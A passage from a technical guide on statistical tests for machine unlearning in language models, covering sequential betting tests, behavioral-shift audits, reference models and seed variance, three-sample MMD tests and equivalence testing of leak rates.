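The test rejects after 250 prompts. The reciprocal of the wealth is 0.046, which is a p-value that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. An ordinary paired test planned for exactly 250 prompts would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.011 on the same data. The sequential p-value is larger because the test lets the evaluator stop at any time.

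With a small $\lambda$, the wealth grows slowly, but a large $\lambda$ loses much of it when the reference leaks. The evaluator can avoid choosing a single value by dividing the starting wealth equally among three values of $\lambda$ and adding up the results. The total is still a valid wealth, and it is always at least a third of what the best of the three would have reached with all the starting wealth.

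### Behavioral shift auditing

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use betting to test whether a model's behavior has moved away from a baseline model's, for example after fine-tuning. The test needs only text from the two models. Both answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1 on a property such as toxicity.

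A small neural network $\phi$ decides how to bet. It learns from all earlier batches which scores are typical of which model, and it must place its bet on the next batch before seeing it. For a batch of $b$ prompts, with baseline scores $s_i$ and scores $s'_i$ from the changed model, wealth is multiplied by

$$S_t = \prod_{i=1}^{b} \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(s_i) - \phi_{t-1}(s'_i)}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

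The network's output always lies between $-q$ and $q$ for some $q$ below 1/2, so no factor can be negative. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ in the definition of unlearning) is the largest difference the evaluator will ignore. The test measures that difference by the "neural net distance" $D$, the largest gap in average output that any permitted network can produce between the two models' scores. Each factor averages at most $(1+D)/e^{\varepsilon}$. If $D$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, this bound is at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies.

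### Results on toxicity and translation

For their first case study, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each. They compared each checkpoint with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance. The test detected almost 80% of changes even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for those further away. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

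Richter and colleagues also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000, on pairs of identical models. In 24 runs per model, it gave two false positives for Llama, two for Gemma and none for Mistral, while the betting test gave only one, for Llama. They present this as inflation from repeated testing, but four false positives in 72 runs is only 5.6%, far below what 160 checks per run should produce. The rate is probably low because both samples came from the same prompts, which makes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test too cautious. There is stronger evidence against repeated checking than this experiment.

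To test the tolerance, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. Average toxicity rose in all five models. The most toxic model, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was further from the baseline than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less. With $\varepsilon = 0.0038$, the distance that a change of sampling settings alone produced in Llama 3, the test detected all five models every time. It detected each model less often as $\varepsilon$ approached that model's distance from the baseline.

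In the translation study, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 8B with and without worked examples in its prompt. The multilingual model Aya-23-8B scored 0.297 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while Llama scored 0.168. The test detected this difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

In a repeat with larger models, the test didn't reject in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts, even though Aya-23-35B's translations scored 0.123, more than 50% higher than Llama 3 70B's 0.079. Worked examples had raised the larger Llama's score to 0.121, so the tolerance was 0.0604, more than eight times the earlier one. Not rejecting meant only that the test hadn't detected a difference larger than the evaluator had already agreed to ignore.

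### What a tolerance costs

Some tolerance is sensible when comparing a model with a reference model never trained on the removed data, because even two properly retrained models differ slightly. Ribero and colleagues say that finding a practical test with such a tolerance for whole output distributions is an open problem. Testing a single score this way is much easier, but it matters how the tolerance enters the bet.

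Richter and colleagues divide wealth by $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every prompt, whether or not anything leaks. At $\varepsilon = 0.0604$, this divides wealth by about 420 over 100 prompts, and the bets must multiply it by more than that for wealth to grow. Bets on rare leaks don't win enough. If the score in the running example is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, the distance between the edited model and the reference is close to 0.04 when $q$ is near 1/2. Yet even the best possible bet makes wealth grow by only about 1.5% per prompt, assuming that the two models leak independently. With a tolerance of 0.02, wealth would shrink on average and the test would almost never reject, although the true distance is twice the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any distance above $\varepsilon$, but the proof assumes that the network finds bets that grow wealth faster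 than the division shrinks it, and such bets may not exist when leaks are rare.

Subtracting the tolerance inside the bet solves this problem. With a tolerance of $\delta$ in the leak rate, the factor becomes

$$1 + \lambda\,(x_t - y_t - \delta).$$

Its average is at most 1 if the edited model's leak rate exceeds the reference's by no more than $\delta$. If the excess is larger, wealth grows when $\lambda$ is small enough. With $\delta = 0.02$ and a well-chosen bet, the test in the running example rejects after about 800 prompts on average.

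Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use this form of bet to decide whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. Their method is designed for expensive human grading. A language model first estimates how each answer will be graded, and the method uses these estimates to choose which answers a person should check. If people check only a few of the answers that the automatic grader is sure about, those few get large weights, so one unexpected grade could wipe out the wealth and every bet has to stay small. A standard allocation that skips such answers needed more human labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. An evaluator looking for rare leaks should expect the same difficulty, because an automatic grader will be confident that most answers are clean.

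### Testing an edited model against the reference

1. Before generating any outputs, fix the source of target prompts, the rule for counting a leak, the tolerance, the significance level and the largest number of prompts the budget allows.
2. Draw a new prompt, take one answer from each model and score both.
3. Update the wealth, using a bet that depends only on earlier rounds.
4. Reject if wealth reaches 20. If the budget runs out first, report the wealth and the number of prompts, with no verdict.

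The second model should be the reference, since a difference from the original shows only that the edit did something.

If the developer has a very large pool of reference outputs, the evaluator can treat the reference's leak rate as known and sample only the edited model. Suppose the reference's rate is 1%. To test whether the edited model's rate is at most 1%, the evaluator can multiply wealth by 5 for every leak and by 0.96 for every clean answer. These factors are the probability of each outcome at a 5% leak rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. Two leaks in the first few answers are enough to reject. If the 1% estimate is wrong and the reference really leaks 3% of the time, wealth will tend to grow even when the edited model matches the reference, and the test will eventually reject.

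Betting also allows the evaluator to choose the next prompt based on earlier answers, for instance by trying more paraphrases of a question that has just produced a leak. This requires a stronger null hypothesis, that the edited model leaks no more than the reference on any prompt, because hand-picked prompts do not measure the average leak rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, develop this idea for audits where the auditor searches for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly. Some of their audits reached a conclusion after 20 observations. They also test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's search will eventually find such a group. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this auditor's search, which supports a general claim about the system only if the auditor would have found any weakness that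 exists.

### When stopping early saves outputs

The sequential test saves the most prompts when the edit has failed badly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, no tolerance and a reference that leaks 1% of the time, it rejects after an average of about 28 prompts if the edited model leaks 30% of the time, 95 if it leaks 10%, and 240 if it leaks 5%. A one-sided fixed-sample test planned to distinguish a 5% leak rate from 1% uses about 220 prompts in every case.

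So an evaluator who guesses the leak rates correctly gains little. To have 80% power in the running example, the betting test needs a budget of about 320 prompts, nearly 50% more than the fixed test. It needs more partly because its threshold of $1/\alpha$ protects against checks that the evaluator may never make. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an evaluator who commits to a maximum sample size can sometimes use a lower threshold.

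A sequential test uses the most queries when the edit has worked, because it finds no residual behavior and runs until the query budget is used up. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports both short and long runs in an experiment on constructed cases of model substitution, with Qwen3 8B as the reference. A betting test stopped after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and after 68 when it was a different model. It stopped within 200 queries in fewer than 1% of runs when only the sampling temperature changed.

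A second threshold lets the evaluator stop early when the evidence favors the null hypothesis. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, wealth is the likelihood ratio between two exact hypotheses, and the evaluator stops when wealth reaches 20 or 1/20. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, compare this test with the best fixed-sample test for telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. The fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. Wald's test needs about 139 on average, whichever coin it is. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, which matches neither hypothesis, the average rises to 235.

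Without that second threshold, a test that never rejects is weak evidence of success. If the edited model leaks 5% of the time and the evaluator stops after 100 prompts, the betting test misses the leak about 93% of the time. More prompts help, but if the test allows a tolerance, its null hypothesis is "nearly equal", and even an endless run without rejection would be compatible with residual behavior up to that tolerance. To show that the behavior is below some limit, the evaluator has to bet against the null hypothesis that it is above the limit, as Usama and Qadir do for model updates.

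### Monitoring a model after release

A developer may change an edited model again after it has passed its tests, and later fine-tuning could bring back the old behavior. Repeating a full evaluation every day would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in services that reveal token probabilities. The method repeatedly requests a single output token and tests whether the average log probabilities have changed. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It can't identify what changed, so the evaluator should rerun the test for leaks whenever it detects a change.

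Those reruns need a correction for multiple testing. For twelve monthly tests that each start from a wealth of 1, Bonferroni raises the rejection threshold from 20 to 240. The evaluator could instead run one test all year, carrying its wealth from month to month and keeping the threshold at 20, but bets lost while the model was clean would delay detection if the leak came back.

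## Choosing the never-trained reference and allowing for training randomness

The tests so far compare an edited model with a single reference model, but retraining the reference with a new random seed would produce a slightly different model. Suppose two such references give the targeted answer 0.8% and 1.4% of the time, only because one happens to guess it more often. With 500 outputs from each, a test will usually miss the difference. With 10,000 from each, a typical result gives a p-value of about 0.00005, even though neither model was trained on the targeted data. With enough outputs, a test would therefore reject even perfect unlearning.

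### Many outputs or many models

Drawing more outputs from the same two models makes the comparison between them more precise, but it doesn't show how much models vary between training runs. Whether a test needs more outputs or more training runs depends on the claim it is meant to support.

| Claim | What the evaluator has to sample |
|---|---|
| This edited model leaks more than this reference | Many outputs from each of the two models |
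| This edited model leaks more than models trained without the data usually do | Many outputs from the edited model and from several references, each trained with its own seed |
| This unlearning method produces models like retrained ones | Many original models, the unlearned models made from them, and many references |

An auditor who has to approve one edited model usually wants to test the claim in the middle row. Each reference then counts as one observation, however many outputs it generates. Suppose five references leak 0.4%, 0.7%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.7% of the time. Their mean $\bar r$ is 1.0% and their standard deviation $s$ is 0.5 points. If leak rates vary roughly normally between training runs, the evaluator can compare the edited model's leak rate $p$ with those of $K$ references by calculating

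$$t = \frac{p-\bar r}{s\sqrt{1+1/K}}.$$

An edited model that leaks 5% of the time has a $t$ of 7.4 and a one-sided p-value just under 0.001. A model that leaks 2% of the time has a $t$ of 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.07, so its extra leaks could be ordinary variation. Training more references might show whether they are, but drawing more outputs wouldn't.

The evaluator can avoid assuming normality by using ranks. If the edited model behaves like one more model trained without the data, it has only a $1/(K+1)$ chance of leaking more than all $K$ references. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires 19 references. The same reasoning works for whole outputs if the evaluator ranks each model by its average MMD from all the others.

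### The protocol of the NeurIPS competition

The unlearning competition at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference, tested the claim in the last row of the table. Triantafillou and colleagues trained a small image classifier to predict people's age group from photos of their faces. Competitors had to make it forget every photo of certain people, about 2% of the training images. More than 1,100 teams submitted methods without seeing the data. The organizers ran each method 512 times and compared the results with 512 models retrained without those photos.

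They repeated the following steps for each forgotten photo:

1. Show the photo to all 1,024 models and record each model's confidence in the correct age group.
2. Try many simple rules for telling unlearned models from retrained ones by that confidence. Some rules use one threshold, and others use two and look at whether the confidence falls between them.
3. Convert the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) of each rule into an estimate of $\varepsilon$, the parameter in the formal definition of unlearning:

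$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

4. Keep the largest estimate, since the failure of a weak rule is poor evidence of forgetting.

If a rule's false positive and false negative rates are both 10% and $\delta$ is negligible, $\hat\varepsilon$ is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. A photo's points halved with each increase of 0.5 in its $\hat\varepsilon$. The organizers averaged the points over all the forgotten photos and reduced the score if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones on other images.

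Keeping the largest of many estimates pushes $\hat\varepsilon$ up. If three retrained models and one unlearned model fall below some threshold, that threshold alone gives an estimate of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, even though a three-to-one split can easily arise by chance. The number of models also caps finite estimates, at about 6.2 with 512 models in each group. The scores are therefore better for ranking methods than for certifying a particular $\varepsilon$. The ranking stayed the same when Triantafillou and colleagues varied the number of models and checked whether the rules were overfitting.

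To save computation, the organizers started all 512 unlearning runs from one original model. The formal definition of unlearning also allows for randomness in training the original, so Triantafillou and colleagues later checked how much this shortcut mattered. They used 1,024 models per group and repeated the evaluation 20 times.

| Setup | Original models trained | Reference models trained |
|---|---|---|
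| New models for every repetition | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Same models in every repetition | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model, as in the competition | 1 | 1,024 |

Reusing the same models gave scores similar to those from training new ones, and the same ranking. Using only one original model gave Fanchuan, a leading entry that adds no random noise, too low a score. A method like this produces similar models every time it starts from the same original, so its models vary less than retrained models do, even if each one could be mistaken for a retrained model.

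Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation requiring far more resources than retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning. A developer could justify such an evaluation by using the same method many times afterward, but would need evidence that the method works equally well on new forget sets.

### How many seeds to use

Many papers, like the competition, test an unlearning method on only one original model, often with several unlearning runs. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* measures how misleading this can be. For each image-classification task, the researchers trained 75 original models and ran each stochastic unlearning method ten times on every one. With $I$ original models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

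$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance that comes from training the original and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance that comes from unlearning. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. For UNSIR, a method that uses specially trained noise to damage what the model knows about a class of images, the two variances in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9. With one original model and ten unlearning runs, the average accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Ten original models with one run each would bring it down to 2.5. Even an unlimited number of runs on one original would leave it at 6.2.

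Training usually costs much more than unlearning, so it can still pay to run the method more than once on each original. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs is

$$J = \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}\ \right\rceil,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from training, $c_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training one model, $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the cost of unlearning and evaluating it once, and the brackets mean rounding up. If half the variance comes from training and training costs five times as much, $J$ is 3. The rest of the budget should go to training more originals. For the methods in the study, the recommended number of runs averages between one and five.

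To estimate accuracy on a fully forgotten class to within one percentage point, an evaluator would need about 12 original models for the Bad Teacher method, 184 for UNSIR and 1,749 for selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set. The SSD figure should be read with caution because the researchers had corrected an error in its published code but kept the old settings. The uncorrected version needed only two. Contrary to the general pattern, most of the variance came from the unlearning runs when the random-labels method had to forget a subclass, such as one kind of vehicle. A small pilot with a few training seeds and a few unlearning seeds would show which source of variance is larger.

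The study also includes a small experiment on TOFU with a Llama model of about one billion parameters and five training seeds. For some methods, forget quality covered nearly its whole range. Forget quality is a p-value, here based on 40 questions, so some of that spread is expected even if the models hardly differ. Training each new model took only about ten minutes, so when the targeted data entered during fine-tuning, an evaluator can often train several originals and several references.

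### A budget for harmless differences

If two properly retrained models differ, an evaluator could allow a small difference before declaring a failure. The hockey-stick divergence allows for this by multiplying the reference's probabilities by $e^{\varepsilon}$ before subtracting them from the edited model's. $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning holds exactly when the divergence is at most $\delta$ in both directions. In the running example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and only leaks considered, the edited model's divergence from the reference is $0.05 - 1.105 \times 0.01$, or about 0.039. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta = 0$, a leak rate of 1% could rise only to about 1.1%.

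Ribero and colleagues tried this budget in their experiment with ten forgotten images, where the most sensitive tests for exact equality had rejected even retrained models. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, and the original network trained for ten epochs (passes through the data). They tested four unlearning methods:

- Finetuning continues training on the remaining images.
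- Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forgotten images.
- SSD weakens the parameters that matter most for those images.
- Random labels trains the model on wrong labels for those images, then on the remaining images with their correct labels.

As controls, they trained models from scratch without the ten images, either for five epochs or with batches of 256 images instead of 128. The reference was a model retrained without the images under the original settings. They produced 5,000 models from each procedure, split them into ten groups of 500, and ran one test on each group. The table shows how often each test rejected. The last column is for a three-sample test, which is explained in the next part.

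| Procedure | MMD, exact equality | Hockey-stick, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Three-sample MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| SSD | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, half the epochs | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, larger batches | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Even with the budget, the hockey-stick test always rejected the model retrained for half as long, though that model's training data never included the ten images, but it usually passed pruned models. A larger budget would allow more harmless variation, but also more traces of the forgotten data.

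These rates are rough because each comes from only ten tests. The true rate behind the 40%, for example, could be from about 12% to 74%. The hockey-stick test gets its p-value by permutation, which simulates identical distributions, so its 5% limit on false positives applies in that case but may not hold for every pair of distributions within the budget.

Ribero and colleagues suggest that a better null hypothesis would be that the unlearned model matches some model retrained without the data, whatever settings were used to retrain it. They know of no practical test of this hypothesis.

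### Closer to the reference or to the original

Ribero and colleagues propose a three-sample test instead. The null hypothesis is that the unlearned model is at least as close to the reference as to the original:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(U,R) \le \mathrm{MMD}(U,O),$$

where $U$, $R$ and $O$ are the unlearned, reference and original distributions. The method comes from earlier work on choosing between generative models. The evaluator estimates both squared distances, subtracts the second from the first, and divides by the standard error of the difference. That standard error has to take into account that both distances use the same sample from $U$. In large samples the result is approximately normal, provided that $U$ differs from both $R$ and $O$, so at the 5% level the test rejects when it exceeds about 1.64.

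The test passed both kinds of retrained model, which the exact tests had wrongly flagged. It also passed random labels and rejected finetuning, pruning and SSD every time. However, a model that is closer to the original can still be close to the reference. The ten images were a tiny part of the training data, so the original and the reference were probably very similar, and a method that changes the original only slightly can stay close to both. This would explain why the hockey-stick test rarely rejected pruning and SSD.

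The passes are also weaker evidence than they look. If a model were exactly as far from the reference as from the original, ten tests at the 5% level would produce no rejections about 60% of the time. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model is closer to the reference should use the opposite as the null hypothesis and make the claim only if the test rejects it.

The results don't show which unlearning methods are best, because Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions, changed only the network's last two layers and did not tune the settings. In her summary, Ribero calls the three rejected methods ineffective at forgetting but gives the same warning about the implementations. SSD was the best approximate method in the experiment by Tu and colleagues.

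### How a leaking model can pass

A more basic weakness of the relative test is that it can pass an edited model that leaks far more often than the reference. Suppose the original model leaks 90% of the time, the edited model 30% and the reference 1%. With the two-category kernel, the edited model's MMD² is 0.17 to the reference and 0.72 to the original, so it passes easily, even though it leaks 30 times as often as the reference. Sampling more outputs wouldn't help, because the null hypothesis is true. With these models, any leak rate below 45.5%, the midpoint between 1% and 90%, counts as closer to the reference.

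The test can also reject a model that never leaks. Suppose an edit makes the model refuse every target question, while the original and the reference never refuse. With separate categories for leaks, refusals and other answers, the MMD² is 1.98 between the edited model and the reference, and 1.82 between the edited model and the original. The edited model is closer to the original, so it would fail the test for forgetting, although its real fault is excessive refusal.

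A stricter version could require the distance to the reference to be at most a tenth of the distance to the original. For leak rates, the ratio of these distances is 29/60, or 0.48, for the model that leaks 30% of the time and 4/85, or 0.05, for the one that leaks 5%, so only the second would pass. With these models, the rule amounts to a limit of about 9.1% on the leak rate, so setting a limit directly would be simpler. The three-sample test is still useful for finding gross failures, such as an edit that has barely changed the model.

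### Why many unlearning methods cannot match retraining

Ribero and colleagues justify the relative test partly with a theoretical result from *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025). The result applies to "local" methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Local methods don't account for the order in which the model learned its training data, but that order affects what unlearning does.

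A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows why. Suppose the model's prediction for the forgotten example is $\theta$ and the correct value is $y$. Gradient ascent tries to increase the squared error $(\theta-y)^2$, so each step changes the weight to

$$\theta + 2\eta(\theta-y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If two models learned from the same data in a different order, their weights differ slightly, and every step multiplies the difference by $1+2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the difference grows by 10% per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

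Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. They train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then apply gradient ascent to $k$ forget examples with inputs $X_U$. After $t$ steps, the difference between the models' weights is

$$\Delta\theta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\Big)^{t}\,\Delta\theta_0.$$

The part of the difference between the two models that affects predictions on the forget examples grows exponentially, and the rest stays the same. Their predictions on new data eventually move so far apart that they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

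If each model has its own reference, retrained in that model's order, the result is weaker for a small number of steps. But the distance between two fixed references doesn't grow with the number of steps, so after enough steps at least one of the unlearned models must fail to match its own reference.

Gradient ascent ruins a model if it runs long enough, so training order matters in practice only if it makes a difference early in unlearning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, math problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, then unlearned them with gradient ascent, NPO or its variant SimNPO. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter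 Llama, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals came first and by 2.9 when they came last. For some models, the effect of unlearning on math accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

Training order also affected whether forgetting carried over to other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of each unsafe answer and then made it unlearn one. Only that phrasing became less likely under four of the six training orders, while both became less likely under the other two. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will remove paraphrases from another.

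The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use the retained data, change the original training to make later unlearning easier, or come with a formal guarantee. Ribero's summary, that a model always keeps a trace unless it retraces its training, is therefore too broad. In practice, evaluators should train the reference through the same stages as the original, in the same order, leaving out only the targeted data. Otherwise the test may detect an effect of training order unrelated to the forgotten material.

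### Testing without a reference

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no retrained model. The test relies on the idea that training on a group of examples leaves a shared pattern in how the model represents them. The evaluator needs three groups of examples: one from the forget set, one that the model was certainly trained on and was meant to retain, and one that it was never trained on.

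For each group, the evaluator splits the examples into two random halves and records the model's activations or final outputs. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence, compares the halves:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in each half, $K$ and $L$ contain the kernel similarities within the two halves, $H$ is a matrix that subtracts averages, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The evaluator shuffles one half 200 times to get 200 values. The model passes if the forget set's values are distributed more like the unseen group's than the trained group's.

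Zhang and colleagues interpret high values as dependence between examples, but this is doubtful. HSIC normally measures dependence between paired observations, such as people's heights and weights, and shuffling destroys the pairing. With a Gaussian kernel, the average over all possible shuffles depends only on how similar the examples within each half are to one another. The method may therefore mostly detect how spread out the model's representations are. It could still be useful for comparing spread, though not for testing independence.

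They first checked the method on retrained models, where they knew which images had been in the training data. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images removed, a ResNet-18 network gave F1 scores of 0.88 with groups of 400 images, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 2,000. Using MMD instead gave 0.70 with groups of 1,000. A simpler network did much worse, with scores of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.82. The score also depended on how far training had progressed. For ResNet-18 with groups of 1,000, it was 0.69 a tenth of the way through training and 0.95 at the 80% mark.

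They then applied the test to unlearned ResNet-18 models, using 100 groups of 1,000 forgotten images. The table gives the share of groups that the test classified as unseen, based on the final outputs, and the models' accuracy on the forgotten images.

| Model | Groups classified as unseen | Accuracy on forgotten images |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 87% | 93.3% |
| Random labels | 84% | 98.6% |
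| SalUn | 52% | 98.5% |
| Sparsity | 51% | 90.6% |
| Unroll | 3% | 99.2% |

A simple membership inference attack had almost the same success rate on the reference, random-labels, SalUn and Unroll models, so the new test detected a failure in Unroll that the attack had missed. But the random-labels model did nearly as well as the reference on the new test, even though it classified the forgotten images about five percentage points more accurately and so evidently retained some of what it had learned from them. The result for Sparsity is hard to interpret because the test scored only 0.62 on control groups from that model. The test also classified 13% of the reference's groups as trained, so its result for a single group is unreliable.

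The method assumes that the forget set is a random sample of the training data, so that the three groups differ only in whether the model learned from them. A set of questions about one author breaks this assumption. TOFU's smallest forget set also has only 40 questions, while Zhang and colleagues used at least 400 examples in their experiments. They tested image classifiers and an image generator but no language models. An evaluator should first check that the test can separate the known trained and unseen groups, because it could not do so in one of Zhang and colleagues' settings.

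### Stand-in references

An evaluator without a true reference can often find a model that is similar in the ways that matter. If the targeted data entered during fine-tuning, the model from before that stage was not trained on it. That model also lacks everything else from the stage, which is why TOFU's base model failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the larger forget sets. If the developer still has the rest of the fine-tuning data, repeating the fine-tuning without the targeted data is better. For a fact that entered during the main training run, an older model may work if its data predate the fact, although it may be worse at guessing.

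Control questions can also substitute for a reference. The evaluator invents several novelists similar to Carmen Montenegro and counts how often the edited model gives their genre as historical fiction. This estimates how often the model would guess that answer for Montenegro without having learned it. The evaluator should also ask the original model these questions, since the edit may have changed how the model answers questions about novelists in general.

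Each stand-in has its own bias, so using several and comparing the edited model with the one that leaks most is safer. Suppose the stand-ins leak in 0.5% to 2% of outputs. If the edited model leaks in 25 of 500 outputs and the worst stand-in leaks in 10 of 500, the p-value is about 0.02. The evidence of residual behavior then doesn't depend on which stand-in is most like the missing reference.

Even without a stand-in for the never-trained model, the edited model's leak rate sets an upper limit on its residual behavior. The reference's leak rate can't be below zero, so an edited model that leaks 5% of the time has at most five percentage points of residual behavior on the tested prompts. If that limit is acceptable, the evaluator doesn't need a reference.

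## Showing that residual behavior is below a stated limit

A test of equality can reveal residual behavior, but failing to reject equality doesn't show that the behavior is gone, because a weak test also fails to reject. With 20 outputs per model, Fisher's exact test fails to detect the running example's 5% leak rate more than 99% of the time, and a grader that overlooks leaks weakens any test further. Treating a high p-value as proof of removal, as some people do with TOFU's forget quality, gives developers a reason to collect less data.

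Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small open language models and then produced 820 unlearned versions. To screen out versions that still knew the four target facts, they compared those facts with other invented facts that no model had seen. With four unseen facts, the smallest p-value their rank test could produce was 1/70. Holm's correction for up to 20 versions at a time required about 1/400, so all 820 versions passed whether or not they still knew the target facts. With 16 unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value fell to 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820.

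### Three null hypotheses

To support a claim of removal, the evaluator has to make residual behavior the null hypothesis. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the difference between the edited model and the reference, and let $\theta$ be the equivalence margin, the largest difference the evaluator will treat as no difference. The last column assumes a good edit, with $\Delta$ well below $\theta$.

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | What happens to a good edit as outputs accumulate |
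|---|---|---|
| No difference, $\Delta = 0$ | The models differ | The test eventually rejects |
| At most the margin, $\Delta \le \theta$ | The difference exceeds the margin | The test rarely rejects |
| At least the margin, $\Delta \ge \theta$ | The difference is below the margin | The test eventually rejects, so the edit passes |

Only a rejection in the bottom row supports removal. The sequential tests with a tolerance use the middle row, where failing to reject leaves the same doubt as before. The three-sample test doesn't establish removal either, because it compares two distances without bounding either one.

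In the bottom row, a false positive means declaring a leaking model clean, and the test limits the probability of that to 5%. A developer with too small a sample of outputs now can't claim success, because the test won't reject the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. Drug researchers were early users because they needed to show that a cheaper medicine worked about as well as an established one.

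### Two one-sided tests on a leak rate

The simplest equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. One takes as its null hypothesis that the edited model's leak rate is at least $\theta$ above the reference's, and the other that it is at least $\theta$ below. If both reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim that the two rates differ by less than $\theta$. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because both tests have to reject. In practice, the evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval,

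$$\hat p_E - \hat p_R \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_E(1-\hat p_E)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_R(1-\hat p_R)}{n}},$$

and checks that all of it lies between $-\theta$ and $\theta$. Here $\hat p_E$ and $\hat p_R$ are the observed leak rates of the edited model and the reference, with $n$ outputs from each.

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. If 2 of 100 outputs from the edited model leak and 1 of 100 from the reference, the interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points. If 8 of 500 and 5 of 500 leak, it runs from −0.6 to 1.8. A test of equality does not reject in either case, but only the larger sample supports a claim of equivalence. In the running example, 25 of 500 outputs from the edited model leak and 5 of 500 from the reference. The interval is 2.2 to 5.8, so the evaluator can conclude that the difference is more than 2 points.

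The table gives approximate sample sizes for 80% power.

| Edited model's leak rate | Reference's leak rate | Margin | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2 points | 420 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 point | 1,700 |
| 2% | 1% | 2 points | 1,800 |
| 5% | 1% | 5 points | 3,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the sample size needed to test a perfect edit. An imperfect edit needs a larger sample because its true difference is closer to the margin, and the required sample size depends on that distance.

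TOST has a reputation for low power because both tests must reject. An evaluator who worries only about extra leaks can drop the lower test, which reduces the number of outputs needed in the first row from 420 to about 310. Without the lower test, though, the evaluator would miss the opposite fault. For example, if the reference guesses a novelist's genre 20% of the time and the edited model refuses every question about her, the difference is −20 points.

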